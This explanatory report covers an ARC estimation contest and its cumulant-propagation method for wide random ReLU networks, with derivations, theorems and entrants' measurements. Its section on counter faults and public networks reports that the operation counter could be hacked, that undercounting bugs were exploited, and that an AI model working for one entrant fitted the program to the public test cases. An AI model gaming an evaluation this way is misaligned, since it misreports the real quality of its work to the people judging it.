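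AIcrowd also capped residual time at 0.4 seconds per network. A program needs some time to run its loops and choose the next flopscope operation, but if it exceeds the cap, it fails and its prediction is set to zero. Hidden arithmetic is against the rules even under the cap, and AIcrowd could disqualify an entry for it. Hiding arithmetic would also help little, because plain Python can do only a tiny fraction of the 2.2 × 10¹² budgeted operations in 0.4 seconds.

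Fast code still mattered under the new rules, but less than before. 504aldo found that the time cap, not the operation count, limited how many times a program could apply Strassen's algorithm. Most of the residual time went to creating new arrays for results. Reusing old arrays cut the residual time from 0.331 to 0.170 seconds in the basic version of the program, which left time for five levels of Strassen's algorithm instead of one. The entry then used 26.8% of the budget instead of 34.6%, and its score improved by the same proportion, with no change in accuracy.

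### Faults in the counter

ARC had warned from the start that entrants could hack flopscope, for example by changing the counts in the computer's memory. ARC held entrants responsible for making sure that their programs, including any written by AI models, did not do this. The better-documented problems were less blatant cases in which flopscope undercounted the computation for an operation that entrants could use.

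In *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides*, the entrant williawa reported that flopscope undercounted the operations needed to solve many systems of equations at once. The leading entry at the time used the error, and williawa asked how to withdraw it. AIcrowd could not withdraw entries, but it corrected the count and promised to regrade the affected ones.

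Another entrant, mliston, disclosed that the computation count for one array-multiplication operation sometimes included the multiplications but not the additions, so an entry could use about twice as many samples within the limit. mliston's best public score, 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, depended on this undercount, so mliston declared it invalid and did not select it for the prize evaluation. A different entry, which mliston described in a write-up, scored 1.334 × 10⁻⁷.

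Such faults were hard to find even for people looking for them. jamesrahenry notes that qi_zhang5 had checked the usual ways of multiplying matrices and found none that were undercounted, because the test didn't cover mliston's case. Phase 2 entrants reported further counting errors. The organisers replied that they would release a corrected version of flopscope and regrade the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

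### Public and private networks

In Phase 1 the grader tested every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, but the public leaderboard used only the public ones. Those networks stayed the same across submissions, and a team could submit 50 times a day. An entrant could therefore tune a program to them, or even have it recognise a network by its name and respond accordingly.

An entrant could improve a leaderboard score without improving the method by choosing the luckiest rotation of the input points for each public network. When the entrant ely2sh rotated one set of points in ten different ways, the error on a single network varied by a factor of between 2.9 and 5.4. Some fitting to the public cases may have been unintentional, as when an AI model working for the entrant violeta fitted its program to them.

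marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to a suspicious entry. It used exactly the same number of operations on every private network, but different numbers on the public ones. That was very unlikely to happen by chance, and marius_binner asked whether the public networks would count towards the prizes.

Prizes depend only on a separate run after each phase, on newly generated networks of the same size with unused random seeds. AIcrowd planned to use statistical analysis to decide how many networks the run needed to distinguish entries with similar scores. It allowed entrants to fit their entries to the public networks but expected the gains to disappear in the separate run.

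For Phase 1, each team could select two entries. If a team selected none, AIcrowd took its two highest-ranked entries on the public leaderboard. Teams could also nominate an entry that the automatic filters had rejected if they believed it had used residual time honestly (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date*, 2026).

Entrants could still train a program on other random networks. A program can apply what it learns from a large collection of random networks to new ones, because they all come from the same distribution. AIcrowd published 1,000 Phase 1 networks with their reference averages, and the organisers confirmed at the town hall that the rules allowed such training. They added that a purely learned estimator was less likely to win the prize for the best algorithmic contribution.

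However, Kerensa and jtel pointed out in discussing Phase 1 that new networks cannot correct an undercount, because code whose arithmetic is undercounted on the public networks will be undercounted just as much on any others. AIcrowd therefore reserved the right to change how much computation each operation counts as during the final evaluation and to rerun the affected entries. It also removed two extreme entries from the public Phase 1 leaderboard.

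## Cumulant propagation, the method ARC wanted to improve

ARC launched the contest to improve on cumulant propagation, its own algorithm for the problem. The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, updating its estimates of the activations' means, covariances and, in versions that use more compute, higher cumulants. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC counts this work among the "crown jewels" of its approach.

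Parts of the method are old. Frey and Hinton published formulas for passing a mean and variance through a ReLU in 1999, and later researchers added covariances. ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) acknowledges that the high-level algorithm was not new when ARC applied it to wide random networks, but the details that make it accurate enough to beat sampling were new.

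### Means and variances

The simplest version is mean propagation. It assumes that the input to each neuron, the weighted sum z before the ReLU, follows a normal distribution with some mean μ and variance σ². The average after the ReLU is then

E[max(z, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t. The formula follows from writing z = μ + σx, with x standard normal. The ReLU's output is nonzero only when x > −μ/σ. This has probability Φ(μ/σ), which gives the term with μ, and the integral of σxφ(x) over this range gives the other term, σφ(μ/σ). When μ is 0, the formula reduces to σ/√(2π), the exact result for the first layer.

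The same kind of integral gives the average square:

E[max(z, 0)²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ).

Subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance.

After the ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. Suppose that every first-layer neuron has these values, and take a second-layer neuron whose weights add up to 1 and whose squared weights add up to 2. Its input has mean 0.564 × 1 = 0.564. If the first-layer activations are uncorrelated, its variance is 0.682 × 2 = 1.363, so σ is 1.168 and μ/σ is 0.483. Looking up Φ(0.483) = 0.686 and φ(0.483) = 0.355 gives a mean after the ReLU of

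0.564 × 0.686 + 1.168 × 0.355 ≈ 0.801,

and a variance of 0.745. A neighbouring neuron whose weights add up to −1 would have a mean of only 0.237.

The third layer's estimate starts from the second layer's means and variances, and each later layer likewise uses those of the layer before it. ARC's version keeps one average variance per layer instead of a separate one for each neuron. The estimate takes about 4n² operations per layer, roughly as many as two forward passes.

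*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas for the output mean and variance of trained networks with one hidden layer. Extending them to deeper networks would require a normal approximation at each layer, as in mean propagation.

### Covariances

Mean propagation ignores correlations between neurons, which exist from the first layer on. At width 256, the cosine of the angle between two first-layer neurons' weight vectors is typically around 1/16, positive or negative. If the cosine is 1/16 and both vectors have squared length 2, the neurons' inputs have a covariance of 2/16 = 0.125.

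Covariance propagation keeps the list of means, μ, and the full n-by-n covariance matrix, Σ. For each layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. Multiply the means by the weights, so that μ becomes Wμ.
2. Multiply the covariance matrix by the weights on both sides, so that Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.)
3. Compute each neuron's mean and variance after the ReLU from the formulas above.
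4. For each pair of different neurons i and j, multiply their covariance by Φ(μ_i/σ_i) Φ(μ_j/σ_j).

The rule for pairs comes from the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Neuron i's input is positive with probability Φ(μ_i/σ_i), so this is also the neuron's average slope. In the example, each neuron's input is positive half of the time, so the rule gives a covariance after the ReLU of 0.125 × ½ × ½ = 0.03125. The exact value, from the angle formula for pairs of first-layer neurons, is 0.03187.

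The 2% difference arises because the rule uses only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. The next term is ½ g_i g_j Σ_ij², where g = φ(μ/σ)/σ. It adds 0.00062, which closes nearly all of the gap. Wu and colleagues leave it out because covariances between different neurons shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their squares soon become negligible. In earlier work from 2026, Kuang and Lin calculated these covariances exactly, but ARC's analysis implies that doing so would barely improve estimates for wide random networks.

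The shortcut would be too inaccurate for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. It would give 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5 instead of 0.682. The error wouldn't shrink in wider networks, because variances stay the same size, so the algorithm calculates them separately.

Tracking covariances changes the estimates noticeably. For the second-layer neuron in the example, correlations between first-layer activations typically raise or lower the input variance by about 0.09, which changes the mean after the ReLU by about 0.013. Tracking them also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to multiply whole matrices. ARC's general-purpose code uses about 7n³ operations per layer, equivalent to about 900 forward passes at width 256. The covariance program in the contest's starter kit needs the equivalent of fewer than 400.

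### Why wide layers are nearly normal

Covariance propagation still treats the inputs to each neuron as normal. This works as well as it does because the sum of many random quantities tends to be normally distributed, even when the quantities themselves are far from normal.

The distribution of first-layer activations is lopsided, and the third cumulant measures the asymmetry. For a single variable, it is the average cube of the deviation from the mean, about 0.92 for these activations. Dividing it by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness, which is 1.64 here.

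If the activations were independent, the third cumulant of a second-layer neuron's input would be

κ = 0.92 × (w₁³ + w₂³ + … + w_n³).

At width 256, a typical weight is about 0.09, and its cube is less than 0.001. About half of the cubes are negative, so they largely cancel when summed. As a result, κ is around 0.04 and the skewness is around 0.025, about 65 times smaller than the activations' skewness.

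A small third cumulant changes the average after the ReLU by approximately

−κ (μ/σ) φ(μ/σ) / (6σ²).

For the example neuron, this is about 0.0008 in size. Covariances shifted the mean by 0.013, around 16 times as much, and 16 is the square root of the width. The close match is partly luck, because the constants depend on the neuron, but ARC's analysis predicts that each further order of cumulants has an effect about √n times smaller. The squared error therefore falls by a factor of about n for each additional order the algorithm tracks.

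This correction is small, but it matters in the contest because its square, about 7 × 10⁻⁷, is close to the squared error of plain sampling with the full Phase 1 budget. An algorithm that ignored cumulants beyond covariances would add that much squared error in one layer.

The third order is much harder to handle because the activations are not quite independent. Besides the third cumulant of each neuron, there is a joint one for every pair and every triple. Those for three different neurons are each only about 1/n in size, but there are about n³ of them, so their squares sum to a total proportional to n. The squares for pairs and for single neurons also sum to totals proportional to n, so an algorithm loses accuracy if it drops any of the three groups.

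### Third and higher cumulants

For three neurons i, j and k with means m_i, m_j and m_k, the third cumulant is

κ_ijk = E[(h_i − m_i)(h_j − m_j)(h_k − m_k)].

A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four variables' deviations from their means, minus what the covariances alone would produce. Wu and colleagues write K for the highest order the algorithm tracks, so mean propagation has K = 1 and covariance propagation has K = 2.

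The weight matrix acts on cumulants of every order in the same simple way. For the third order, the cumulant of the next layer's inputs a, b and c is

κ_abc = Σ_ijk W_ai W_bj W_ck κ_ijk.

This is exact, so all of the approximation happens at the ReLU.

There the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to a particular normal distribution. Each neuron gets its own expansion, based on its own mean and variance. The method then expresses each cumulant after the ReLU as a sum of products of expansion coefficients and earlier cumulants. For three different neurons, the largest terms are

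f_a f_b f_c κ_abc + g_a f_b f_c κ_ab κ_ac + f_a g_b f_c κ_ab κ_bc + f_a f_b g_c κ_ac κ_bc,

where f is Φ(μ/σ), the average slope, g is φ(μ/σ)/σ as before, and κ_ab is the covariance of a and b.

The first product passes on the existing third cumulant. The other three would appear even if the inputs were normal, because they depend only on covariances. Each ReLU therefore adds new non-normality, and the next weight matrix then brings the distribution closer to normal.

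In general, there is one term for each way of linking the neurons through shared cumulants, and for a ReLU there are infinitely many terms. The algorithm keeps the terms that shrink slowly as the width grows and discards the rest. It also discards nearly all the cumulants above order K.

Wu and colleagues found that two kinds of exception were essential:

- When a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, as in κ_iij, the usual shortcut fails for the same reason that it fails for variances. The algorithm expands powers of the ReLU, such as its square, to calculate these cases separately.
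- When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from the next order up. For K = 1 this is the average variance. For K = 3 it is the sum of all the fourth cumulants of the form κ_iijj, in which neurons appear in pairs. These are about 1/n in size, larger than the n^(−3/2) typical of four different neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the two adjustments by removing both. Without them, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the networks became wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found such details only after it had redirected its research toward outperforming sampling.

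### Third cumulants without the n³ array

A direct implementation with K = 3 stores an n-by-n-by-n array of third cumulants, which is about 17 million numbers at width 256 and more than a billion at width 1,024. Multiplying the array by the weight matrix along each of its three dimensions takes on the order of n⁴ operations per layer.

The factorised version never builds this array. It stores three matrices, A, B and C, from which anyone could compute a given entry as

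κ_ijk = Σ_m A_im B_jm C_km,

averaged over the six possible orders of i, j and k. To apply the weights, the algorithm only has to replace A, B and C with WA, WB and WC.

This is possible because of how the ReLU creates third cumulants. In the term f_a g_b f_c κ_ab κ_bc, neurons a and c are connected only through b. The same term can therefore take the form

Σ_m (f_a κ_am) (g_b I_bm) (f_c κ_cm),

where I_bm is 1 if b and m are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. The sum has only n terms, so n columns in each of the three matrices are enough to represent this contribution for all n³ triples. Including the smaller terms and the corrections for repeated neurons, each layer adds 6n columns. The algorithm carries the old columns forward and appends the new ones. Its final estimate is exactly the same as that of the direct version.

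The number of columns grows with every layer, so the total cost grows with the square of the depth. ARC counted the operations in its code for a network with L hidden layers, and the largest terms were

- (7/3)n⁴L + 252n³L for the direct version
- 30n³L² + 39n³L for the factorised version.

By these formulas, factorising at width 256 saves computation up to about 27 layers and requires more beyond that. It saves memory only up to 14 layers, because after ℓ layers the three matrices hold 18n²ℓ numbers, which is more than n³ once ℓ exceeds n/18.

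By the same formula, the factorised third-order version would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ operations on a warm-up network, a little over half of the contest's budget for that round. It would need 5.4 × 10¹¹ on a Phase 1 network, twice that phase's budget, and 8.9 × 10¹² on a Phase 2 network, four times that phase's budget. Entrants who wanted to use third cumulants in the prize rounds would have had to find a way to track them with fewer operations.

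Wu and colleagues also describe an "augmented" version that tracks part of the cumulants of order K + 1. It is more accurate but takes more computation, which makes it a useful compromise between orders K and K + 1.

### What ARC proved

The paper's main theorem compares the algorithm with sampling as the width n grows. It makes these assumptions:

- The number of hidden layers is fixed.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
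- The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n.
- The target for the squared error, ε², may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

Under these conditions, the direct algorithm reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) over random weights in time O(n²/ε²). Sampling takes the same time up to a constant factor, since it needs 1/ε² forward passes of about n² operations each. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised algorithm takes O(n/ε²), which is n times faster.

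With constants and depth left out, the trade-off for each version looks like this:

| Version | Squared error | Cost | Cost of sampling for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| K = 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| K = 3, direct | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n⁵ |
| K = 3, factorised | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| K = 4, factorised | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The factorised versions appear to be faster than sampling by a factor of n² here, although the theorem guarantees only a factor of n. This is because the table shows the most favourable targets and K has to be a whole number. If the target is only slightly below 1/n², covariances are not enough and the algorithm needs K = 3, which takes n³ time. Sampling could reach that target in little more than n⁴ time, so the advantage is only about a factor of n.

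To prove the theorem, Wu and colleagues first bounded the size of the true cumulants at every layer. They then showed by induction that the errors from discarding terms stay small enough as they pass from one layer to the next.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the contest's networks. The series of terms is finite for a polynomial but infinite for ReLU, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the ReLU series to converge at any fixed width. A proof for ReLU would have to show that cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms becomes accurate as the width grows. Some of ReLU's expansion coefficients, such as g = φ(μ/σ)/σ, can also become very large when a neuron's variance is close to zero, so the proof would have to show that this rarely causes problems. ARC believes that the result extends to ReLU and most other activation functions, and its measurements support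 this.

The theorem also doesn't cover the case where the network's width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. A sampler can always run more inputs, but cumulant propagation can only raise K, which does not necessarily help with a narrow network.

The theorem also doesn't specify how the error depends on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The same ratio of depth to width acts as an effective depth in Hanin's *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2024), but Hanin studied how outputs vary over random weights, not random inputs.

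### Measurements against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each size, Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm with K from 1 to 4 on five random networks. They computed the reference averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples and divided each squared error by the variance of a single forward pass.

At width 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

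| Hidden layers | Factorised versions compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times more accurate |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times more accurate |
| 8 | less accurate once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. Wu and colleagues also tried a standard quasi-Monte Carlo method, which improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

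The algorithm did poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and raising K could make its estimates worse. Some errors were more than ten times the variance of a single forward pass, so running the network once on a random input would have given a better estimate.

On networks with four hidden layers, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the width was large, as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues found similar patterns with two other activation functions, GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1).

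The comparisons count operations in a way that somewhat favors ARC's method. A cumulant such as κ_ijk has the same value in any order of i, j and k, so good code would calculate it only once. ARC's code repeats some of that work, and Wu and colleagues subtracted the repetitions from the count. When measured by running time on a graphics processor, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally compared less well than they did by operation count. Wu and colleagues attribute this to slow Python code that handles a small part of the calculation, and they expect more engineering to fix it.

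The rare-event experiments, on networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, test more directly whether tracking third cumulants helps. One alternative method sampled the network to estimate the mean and variance of each final neuron's input, then assumed a normal distribution. It did about as well as covariance propagation, so most of the error came from ignoring higher cumulants. A second method also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better. Third-order propagation was more accurate still, and remained so down to probabilities of around two in a hundred million.

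Wu and colleagues also used covariance propagation to train a small "student" network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random "teacher" network 16 neurons wide. Both had four hidden layers. Each training step adjusted the student's weights to reduce a calculated estimate of its average squared difference from the teacher. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs with similar computation per step. One possible reason is that random sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, while systematic errors in the calculated estimate can keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction.

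Depth remained the method's main weakness. At width 256, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, as conjectured. If the pattern continues beyond the 12 layers ARC tested, going from the warm-up's 8 layers to Phase 1's 32 would make the third-order squared error 4³ = 64 times larger. Wu and colleagues believe that some sample-free algorithm can avoid this growth, but they had not found one when the contest began.

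## Why the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth

Phase 1 used 32-layer networks, so entrants had a reason to test ARC's algorithm well past the 12 layers that ARC had tried. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), the entrant hyojun_kwon ran ARC's code on random networks 256 neurons wide, three at each of four depths. The table shows the factor by which tracking third cumulants (K = 3) reduced the squared error compared with stopping at covariances (K = 2), and how fast the third-order error grew with depth.

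| Hidden layers | Gain of K = 3 over K = 2 | Growth of the K = 3 error since the previous depth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46× | – |
| 8 | 55× | 3.1× |
| 16 | 8× | 7.9× |
| 32 | 1.3× | 11.8× |

The squared error of third-order cumulant propagation rose from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with 4 layers to 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 32. At 32 layers it was barely better than covariance propagation, which had an error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and on one of the three networks the third cumulants made the estimate worse. Plain sampling with the full Phase 1 budget is more than a hundred times as accurate.

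In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, another entrant, pscamillo (2026), ran the same code on 12 networks with 32 layers and got an average third-order error of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. ARC's conjecture implies that the error relative to the output's variance grows 64-fold between 8 and 32 layers. Both figures suggest faster growth. The measured error grew 50- to 90-fold while the variance fell by a factor of more than four, so their ratio grew roughly 200- to 400-fold. These numbers are rough because the error varies a lot from one network to the next.

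Fourth cumulants still helped at 8 layers, reducing the error to between 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. At 16 layers the calculation ran out of memory on a machine with 61.5 GB, and at 32 layers it ran out on one with 122 GB. According to hyojun_kwon, ARC said at the town hall that it expected trouble with higher orders mainly in very narrow networks, such as those of width 16. These measurements show similar trouble at width 256 once the network is deep enough.

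### How an error in the mean survives

Almost all of the final error comes from the estimated means. When hyojun_kwon gave the last layer the true mean of each neuron's input and changed nothing else, the squared error fell from 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. jamesrahenry describes a similar test by the entrant amalgonim, in which true means with estimated variances gave an error of 1.37 × 10⁻⁶, and true variances with estimated means gave 7.07 × 10⁻⁵.

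To see why errors in the means last so long, suppose that every estimated mean in some layer is slightly wrong. The next weight matrix mixes these errors and, because the squared weights average 2/n, doubles the sum of their squares on average. The ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the neuron is active.

Near the input, most neurons are active about half of the time. The ReLU therefore halves each error and quarters its square, which more than offsets the doubling by the weights. This stops being true deeper in the network. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, 2026) found that the typical size of μ/σ rises from 0.47 in the second layer to 3.3 in the last. By then about half of the neurons are active for almost every input and pass their errors on in full, while most of the others are almost never active and pass on nothing. The ReLU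 then keeps about half of the total squared error and the weights double it, so existing error stays about the same size from layer to layer. Each layer also adds a little new error, so the total grows with depth.

trim_qewas also measured how much of each layer's error was new. In the first several layers, about 75% of it came from errors in the previous layer's means. In layers 24 to 30 the share was 97%, and the approximation made in the layer itself contributed less than 2%. Improving the formula for a single layer therefore achieves little. Even after trim_qewas corrected each layer's formula by its exact error, the final relative error only fell from 0.480% to 0.403%.

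The error builds up across layers rather than coming from a single one. In hyojun_kwon's tests, supplying the true means for the first 8 layers achieved 56% of the possible improvement, and doing so for the first 12 achieved 71%. New errors then built up in the remaining layers.

The approximation fails on neurons that are active for some inputs and inactive for others. trim_qewas showed this by adjusting a network's weights until the neurons from layer 8 on stopped switching between the two, which reduced the estimator's squared error by a factor of 232. Giving the neurons biases also helped, because a bias makes a neuron switch less often. A bias of 0.15 reduced the relative error by a factor of six, so the contest's bias-free networks are an unusually hard case.

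### Corrections that make the answer worse

Many entrants tried to fix the accumulated error by making one part of the calculation more accurate, and found that the final answer got worse. jamesrahenry explains that errors from different layers tend to point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Random disturbances die out as they pass through the layers, but a correction that consistently pushes in one direction upsets this balance, and its effect grows about 16-fold.

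When trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones at every layer and recalibrated the estimator's other constants, the squared error still became 8.5 times larger. hyojun_kwon made the same replacement in a different estimator, and the error became ten times larger.

This is less strange than it looks. The variance of a neuron's input is

Σ_i w_i² Var(h_i) + Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j Cov(h_i, h_j).

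If the estimated variances are too small and the covariance terms are too large by a similar amount, the total is about right, and correcting only the variances makes it too large. trim_qewas trained a model to predict the errors in the standard deviations. It explained 84% of their variation on networks it had not seen, but the best results came from applying none of the correction.

Learned replacements for the whole layer formula failed in a related way. hyojun_kwon trained one whose error in the means was 40% smaller than the standard formula's over a single layer. Applied 32 times in a row, it gave a squared error of 1.1 × 10⁻², more than a hundred times the standard formula's 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. After a few layers its inputs were its own slightly wrong outputs, and unlike the standard formula, it amplified those errors.

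Corrections worked better when entrants fitted them to the estimator's actual path through the network, including the effects of earlier corrections. In a *Phase 1 write-up* on this approach, jamesrahenry reported a raw error of 5.89 × 10⁻⁶, about one-eighth of the error without the corrections. The adjusted score was 9.97 × 10⁻⁷, still worse than plain sampling.

### The unexplained factor of 0.992

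The simplest and most effective correction was to multiply every estimate by 0.992. pscamillo tried to predict the error of covariance propagation from 15 quantities that the algorithm already computes, and only the estimate itself turned out to matter. The estimates were too high by a nearly constant proportion, and scaling them down reduced the squared error from 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.59 × 10⁻⁵.

The size of the improvement makes sense. If the squares of the final means average close to 1, an overestimate of 0.8% produces a squared error of 0.008², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is most of the original error.

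The factor is also very stable. The best values for 100 individual networks averaged 0.9916, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. pscamillo repeatedly fitted the factor on 80 networks and tested it on the other 20, and each fit was within about 0.0001 of 0.9921. jamesrahenry notes that the entrant andrei_bulzan arrived at 0.9928 while calibrating a different estimator.

This one multiplication reduced the error at least as much as tracking third cumulants did. On pscamillo's 12 networks, covariance propagation with the factor had an average error of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for ARC's third-order code. The version with the factor was more accurate on 8 of the 12 networks and used about 1/500 of the computation.

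Nobody has derived the number 0.992 from the equations. pscamillo did narrow down where it comes from:

- The best factor is 1.000 after the first layer and falls steadily to 0.992, so the bias builds up along the way.
- The bias is larger in deeper networks and smaller in wider ones. Rescaling the initial weights does not change it.
- Skewness in the final layer cannot explain it, because the skewness is positive for about half of the neurons and negative for the rest.
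- Nearly all final-layer inputs have heavier tails than a normal distribution. But the mean input is typically about three standard deviations from zero, where the ReLU is almost linear, so the tails barely affect the average.

A result from trim_qewas explains why a single correction factor is enough. If the estimator's means and standard deviations in one layer are all too large by some proportion, everything it computes for later layers is too large by the same proportion. Overestimates from different layers therefore multiply into one number at the end. The result does not explain the correction factor's value.

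The error that remains after the correction is much harder to predict. pscamillo's models explained about 94% of its variation at layer 2, but they explained less with depth and none of it by the final layer. The error also points in different directions in different networks, and capturing 95% of it across 60 networks took 46 components.

### Estimators that receive the true moments

Two entrants measured how well the method would do if it tracked means and covariances perfectly. They used oracle tests, which replace one of an estimator's internal quantities with its true value, obtained by running the network on a very large number of inputs. This gives an upper limit on how much a better estimate of that quantity could improve the results.

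trim_qewas's entry took a weighted average of two estimates. The one from covariance propagation had a squared error of 2.34 × 10⁻⁵, and the one from sampling had 1.92 × 10⁻⁶. With the true means and covariances at every layer, the first error became 31 times smaller, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. When two independent estimates have squared errors V and E, the best weighted average of them has an error of

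V × E / (V + E),

which is 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ here. The entry ran at the minimum multiplier of 0.1, so its score would be about 5.4 × 10⁻⁸. trim_qewas gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with the entry's real score of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. It would have been in about fifth place on the public leaderboard at the time, which still included an entry that AIcrowd later removed.

trim_qewas warned that this figure had no independent check, but keenanpepper's test comes close to being one. keenanpepper had trained a neural network on about half a million random networks to carry moments from layer to layer without sampling. Given the true means and covariances at every layer, it reached a raw error of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, according to jamesrahenry, almost the same as the 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ implied by trim_qewas's result. That was 4.7 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. Because of the multiplier floor, however,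 keenanpepper expected the score to improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0.

These limits leave little room to win with better means and covariances. Team Puffi scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ with a method built on carefully chosen input points. Even perfect means and covariances would have improved on that score by less than a factor of two, and no entrant's estimates came close to perfect.

The limits do not apply to methods that also use higher cumulants. When trim_qewas supplied each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants as well, the projected score improved to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, although a second estimation method gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Some entrants had concluded that such corrections were useless even with true values, but amalgonim traced several of these results to a sign error in the third-cumulant term. jamesrahenry reports that applying the term with the right sign at the last layer made the estimate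 about ten times more accurate. Applying it at every layer still made the estimate worse because it disturbed the cancellation between errors.

### Where sampling catches up

ARC's method had beaten sampling at 4 layers and width 256, but it lost badly at 32 layers. keenanpepper asked whether depth or width was responsible, so jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic estimate with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, using 48 networks per combination at the greater depths. To equalise the computation, jamesrahenry set the number of forward passes for sampling to twice the network's width.

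ARC's conjecture predicts that the squared error of covariance propagation, relative to the output's variance, grows like (L/n)². On the same scale, the squared error of sampling with 2n passes is 1/(2n). The ratio of the two is proportional to L²/n, so the depth at which they are equal should grow with the square root of the width. The last column below applies this rule, starting from 32 layers at width 256.

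| Width | Measured depth where sampling catches up | Depth from the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The measurements are coarse, but they fit the rule at every width. At 12 layers the analytic estimate was better at all five widths, as the rule also predicts.

At the Phase 1 size, covariance propagation nearly tied with sampling that used only 512 forward passes. The median ratio of the analytic error to the sampling error was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.38. With an output variance of 0.0405, 512 passes give a squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ that pscamillo measured for uncorrected covariance propagation. With the contest's full budget, sampling becomes more than a hundred times as accurate, while covariance propagation does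 not improve. On the contest's own measure, pscamillo's uncorrected version scored 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 12 times worse than plain sampling.

Fitted corrections improved the analytic estimate by a factor of 5 to 10, which would move the crossover to deeper networks. Phase 2's networks, 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, are well within the region where the analytic estimate is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

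### A compressed fourth cumulant

Higher cumulants contain information that means and covariances lack, but tracking them in full takes too much computation, so an obvious idea is to keep only their most important parts. According to hyojun_kwon, ARC said at the town hall that its most promising way to handle depth was a similar idea, a refinement of the covariances that would spend more computation on the few directions in which the activations vary most.

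In the last layers, a method that keeps only the few largest directions would discard much of the non-normality, which is in the many small directions. The largest directions contain most of the variation, but they combine contributions from many neurons, which makes them nearly normal. In a measurement by trim_qewas, using exact third cumulants improved the estimate by a factor of 10.5, while cumulants computed from only the 3 largest directions improved it by a factor of 1.2, and those from the 32 largest by a factor of 3.1.

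Team Puffi compressed the fourth cumulants differently. Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks* describes the team's estimator, SSC, which uses no sampled inputs. SSC keeps ARC's method for cumulants up to the third order and takes its treatment of the fourth from cosmology, where a density fluctuation larger than the region astronomers survey can shift all their measurements together.

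A simple case shows how a shared shift produces fourth cumulants. Suppose that a set of variables is normal with mean zero, but that its covariance matrix depends on a hidden random number s with mean zero:

Σ(s) = Σ + sR.

The matrix R describes how every covariance responds to s. Averaged over s, the variables are no longer normal, and their fourth cumulants are

κ_ijkl = Var(s) · (R_ij R_kl + R_ik R_jl + R_il R_jk).

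One matrix R therefore determines all the fourth cumulants. At width 256 it has about 65,000 entries, while a full table of fourth cumulants has more than 4 billion. At every layer, SSC rebuilds the fourth cumulants from up to four such response patterns and a small matrix of fitted coefficients that sets how strongly they combine. Team Puffi fitted the coefficients on 160 public networks and fixed them before the final tests. It defended the fitting by pointing out that physicists also absorb complicated processes into a few coefficients.

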